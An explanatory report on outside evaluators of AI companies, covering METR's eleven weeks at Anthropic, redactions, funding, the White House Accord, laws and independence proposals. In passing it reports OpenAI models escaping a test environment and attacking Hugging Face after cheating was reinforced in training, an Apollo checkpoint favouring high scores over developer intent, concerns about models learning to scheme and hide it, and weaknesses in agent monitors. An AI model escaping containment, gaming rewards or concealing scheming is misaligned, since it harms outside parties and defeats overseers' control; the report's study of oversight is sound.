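METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems. Apollo Research, which began in London, looks for scheming, which is when an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government, tests models for dangers such as helping with cyberattacks.

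| | METR | Apollo Research | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses it | The company agrees to each review | The company agrees to each evaluation | The institute asks to test a model, and the company agrees |
| Who pays | Donors and, in small part, governments | Philanthropic donors, when it began in 2023 | The British government |
| Access | Ranges from a model before release to internal records and staff | Models before release and, in one OpenAI project, versions saved during training | Models before release, under voluntary agreements |
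| Who controls publication | METR writes the conclusions, but companies can remove confidential evidence | Apollo publishes its own papers, and companies report some of its results | The institute publishes selected results and withholds sensitive details |

None of the three can force a company to cooperate. They differ more in their funding. METR takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. Its donors include the UK AI Security Institute, and it earns a little from a contract with the European Union's AI Office. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. METR therefore has no company fee to lose, unlike an auditor in Gujarat, who could lose the next year's fee for reporting too much pollution. But the companies do give it large numbers of free tokens, the units in which they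 sell access to their models.

METR's first Frontier Risk Report, from May 2026, shows how METR usually handles publication. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read their chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. METR wrote a private report for each company. According to METR's announcement, reproduced in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies then approved which confidential evidence METR could publish but had no editorial control.

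### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that this access had begun with a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees received company equipment and workspace.

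METR had been working at Anthropic since August 12 to find out how much AI was speeding up the development of the next AI. This matters for safety because if each model helps to build a stronger one, overseers have less time to examine each one. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says METR's effort was equivalent to two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. METR interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and studied records of test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

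Anthropic could turn down individual requests, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got more access than it expected. The access included test scores for unreleased models and time with researchers who could explain them. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic did not offer them. METR therefore checked the company's records and claims but did no new testing of its models.

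In findings published on November 5, most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, where a grader can tell whether the answer is right. METR said it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

Part of the evidence came from an index that combines many tests into one score. METR estimated that Anthropic's score had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only uncertainty in the models' scores. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

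Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models.

METR guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, with the rest due to other factors such as hiring. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. In informal polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Brinsa reports that METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait weeks for a training run.

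### What Anthropic had said in August

Anthropic said publicly in its August 2026 risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, in which, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2.

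METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. It judged that the public report had understated the speed-up, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public statement was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. METR's later figures do not clearly contradict it. If Anthropic was working at twice its old rate and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.8 times the old one. But people who read only the public report could not have known that Anthropic thought it might already have passed 2. METR could raise the objection because it had seen the private version.

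The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

On November 10, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic announced in an amended S-1 that it had met the threshold. It said it based this conclusion on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what current models had done. METR's criticism may have influenced the decision, but Anthropic's explanation does not make clear whether it did.

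### What Anthropic removed, and why

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but METR could disclose the removals and say whether its findings depended on the missing information. The assessment reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still share its broadest conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

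Earlier redactions had been less serious. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, Sato, a METR staff member, wrote that the redactions had not affected METR's conclusions. They had covered details such as longer extracts from the model's reasoning. But readers of the Anthropic assessment had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR put it. METR wrote that much of the missing evidence had several plausible explanations, so another expert might have read it differently.

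Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. According to Brinsa, he accepted that METR's work was harder for outsiders to check without the missing evidence, but argued that the evidence had commercial value and might help competitors speed up their research.

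That argument is serious because, if rapid AI progress is dangerous, publishing a recipe for faster progress could harm the people the oversight is meant to protect. Anthropic also points out that malicious actors could use some safety information. Secrets can also leak from an outside evaluator. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public AI models from it in March, then probed its systems in May but failed to reach internal data. METR found no sign that they had obtained sensitive information, but it regarded both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

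Anthropic would also want to keep the same facts secret for purely commercial reasons, so an outsider cannot tell which motive led to a particular redaction. METR recorded the company's explanation without endorsing it. Governments can be just as secretive. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the Trump administration would keep its method for vetting new models private and share it only with selected companies.

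### Criticising a company that can withdraw access

METR relies on Anthropic's permission to see its records, yet it contradicted the company in public and told readers how much evidence was missing. It had done something similar when it reviewed the research section of Anthropic's earlier February risk report and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion" (METR, 2026). METR faulted the staff survey behind that conclusion for its small sample and the framing of its questions. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, some of which METR had seen through other projects.

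After this criticism, Anthropic gave METR's staff more access in August and October. METR has also published accounts of weaknesses its staff found in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor AI agents inside the companies. The work took three weeks in each case. These episodes suggest that an evaluator can find fault with a company and keep working with it.

They are weaker evidence of what would happen if a finding were more damaging. METR agreed with Anthropic on the most important point, that the July models carried little risk of catastrophe. Amodei had already warned in September that AI was speeding up AI research. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that its models are improving twice as fast as before. A harder test would come if METR concluded that Anthropic should not release a model it was counting on for revenue.

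Even a selfless evaluator has a reason to hold back criticism. Suppose, with invented numbers, that METR expects to do five more reviews at a company and has a 0.3 chance of getting a serious problem fixed in each. It can then expect 1.5 fixes from future access. If harsh criticism raises the chance of losing all that access by 20 percentage points, the expected loss is 0.3 fixes. METR should still speak up if doing so has a 0.5 chance of fixing the current problem, but it does more good by staying quiet if the chance is only 0.2. A ban on company funding would not change this calculation, because money plays no part in it. The loss of access belongs in k in the decision rule.

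A company can also avoid criticism by limiting what the evaluator looks at. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's Ryan Greenblatt, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk spent six days at OpenAI and used roughly 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct how the AI agents had communicated. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose during training. OpenAI said that cheating had increased during training and that training had then reinforced it. The investigators could not check this explanation, although knowing how the behaviour arose might help most to prevent another attack.

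In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to check it at all, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away whatever authority it has. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its employees have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies. METR also worked from a shared research centre that hosted some of those companies' staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to withdraw.

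METR has criticized Anthropic, so these ties do not prevent all dissent. They could still make METR's staff gentler in ways that outsiders would not notice, as friendships seem to have done on company boards. METR is open about the ties, which at least lets readers take them into account.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists four layers of protection: safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering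 whether to give it legal force.

Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that all six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, on January 31, 2027. Until then, an auditor could check whether a company follows its own policy, but a company with a weak policy would easily pass.

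Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies choose and pay their auditors, unless the January standards change this. Gujarat's auditors invented pollution readings under the same arrangement. An AI company that wants public trust may well choose a strict auditor, but a company that wants quick approval can look for a lenient one.

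The word "auditor" may also cover very different organisations. Anthropic describes the pledge as working with "independent external auditors or evaluators", so a group that mainly tests models might satisfy it. Besides METR, Anthropic uses SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Accenture, a consulting firm. By Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it. Accenture announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to help businesses adopt Claude, so it could lose more business than METR by quarrelling with Anthropic.

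### What the law requires

Laws in the United States and Europe differ on whether a company needs an outside assessment at all.

| Law or code | Takes effect | What it requires of outside assessment |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Large developers must describe how they use outside assessors and disclose how far outsiders were involved, but need not hire any |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Much the same as California, with no compulsory audit |
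| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | August 2025 | Companies that sign must have independent evaluators test their riskiest models, with some exceptions |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2028 | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must commission a yearly compliance audit and publish a summary |

The European code comes closest to requiring model tests, while Illinois law requires an audit. The code also obliges companies to give evaluators adequate access, information and time, which addresses METR's dependence on goodwill. But a company can skip outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searches properly and finds nobody qualified. Signing the code is optional, and Meta refused in 2025. Under both the code and the Illinois law, the company still commissions its own evaluator or auditor.

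Under SB 53, California enforces the safety framework a company writes for itself, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This makes the company's promises legally binding, but it also gives the company a reason to promise less. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework commits it to working with third parties on evaluations and safeguard tests. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the European code. Not For Private Gain points out that the newer framework says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input.

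OpenAI could break its promise in the older framework without violating the newer one, and only violations of the newer one expose it to penalties under SB 53. It may have wanted flexibility for ordinary reasons, such as the scarcity of suitable evaluators, and it has continued to work with METR. But an evaluator OpenAI chose not to invite would have no obvious grounds for saying the company had broken the newer framework.

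### Proposals for stronger independence

Evaluators of AI companies face five main pressures. They need access from the company, may need its fees, may want a job there later, may have friends there, and often have to trust data that the company selected. The proposals below address different pressures.

| Proposal | Pressure it reduces | Pressures it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Audits with deep access to confidential information | Reliance on data the company selects | Fees, future jobs, social ties, and access unless the law guarantees it |
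| Companies pay, but somebody else picks the auditor | Fees | Access, future jobs, social ties and reliance on company data |
| Tests that hide the questions from the company | Reliance on the company not to prepare for the test | Access, fees, future jobs and social ties |
| Outside checks during training | Reliance on the company's account of how a model developed | Access, fees, future jobs and social ties |
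| Evaluators inside labs, required by law | Access | Future jobs, social ties, and fees if the company pays |

The most detailed plan is *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage, Noemi Dreksler and 46 colleagues. Brundage led policy research at OpenAI and now runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). The plan sets out four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and trust much of what the company tells them. At the highest, they check continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them. If the level were published, readers would know how much to trust a favourable audit. METR had unusual access to Anthropic's records, but its eleven weeks of work there fell far short of the highest level.

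Auditors with deep access to a company may still depend on it for fees. AVERI refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives, though it accepts free use of several companies' models. That policy could be hard to sustain if dozens of companies needed yearly audits. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* quotes Brundage suggesting a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select". He also raised the idea of a fund that the whole industry pays into. Either would resemble the random assignment and central payment that made Gujarat's auditors more honest. Whoever picked the auditors would also need protection from the companies.

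In August 2026 AVERI and Google showed that an evaluator can test a model without revealing the questions. Evaluators usually send their questions to the company's own servers, where staff could read them and train the next model to do well on them. AVERI and Google instead used a sealed section of a computer in Google's cloud:

1. AVERI and Google approved the code that the machine would run.
2. Google supplied its model in encrypted form, and AVERI supplied its questions in the same way.
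3. The machine ran the test, with neither side able to see the other's material.
4. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers.

The trial used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model that was already a year old. AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent, because it couldn't see some of Google's code and Google's own services helped to verify that the machine was secure. AVERI gave its results to Google in confidence, and nobody published a safety score. Hiding the questions makes a test harder to cheat, but the company can still withhold a bad result if it controls publication.

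Apollo Research wants outsiders to examine a model while it is still in training. Its researchers argue that a model might start to scheme partway through training and then learn to hide this before the final tests. Evaluators would first test versions saved during training. With more access, they would also read the training data, and then review how staff responded to each warning sign. A company might respond to alarming reasoning by training the model to produce reasoning that looks better. Such corrections could each seem sensible but together teach the model to conceal what it was doing.

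Apollo has begun testing saved versions itself. It ran an experiment on an OpenAI model with no safety training, using a scenario about breaking a promise. A late version favored whatever would score well over what its developers wanted 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier version. Apollo hopes to do such assessments for companies, so it has an interest in the idea. It also expects them to be cheaper for companies than tests that delay a release, because evaluators could do them while training continues.

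Amodei's November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes legislation that would put evaluators inside leading labs, require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. His September essay compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors governments place inside banks. As Gyges pointed out, the comparison was weak while Anthropic could end METR's access at will, but a law could fix that. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning large companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Smaller competitors might indeed find the requirements harder to afford.

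Working inside a lab every day would probably strengthen evaluators' friendships with its staff and might make a job there more attractive. People in this field already move between companies and their evaluators. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Regularly moving evaluators between labs and requiring them to wait before joining a company they had assessed would limit these ties. Both would be difficult while so few people have the necessary skills.

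Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, doubts that the field is ready for audits. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) argues that companies do not yet make standard safety claims that an auditor could prove or disprove. Financial auditors can compare a company's accounts with established rules, but researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and training may simply teach models to do well on the existing tests. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish more of the evidence, so that researchers can debate what it means and develop standards from it. This would reduce reliance on a few evaluators with privileged access, but it conflicts with the companies' case for confidentiality.
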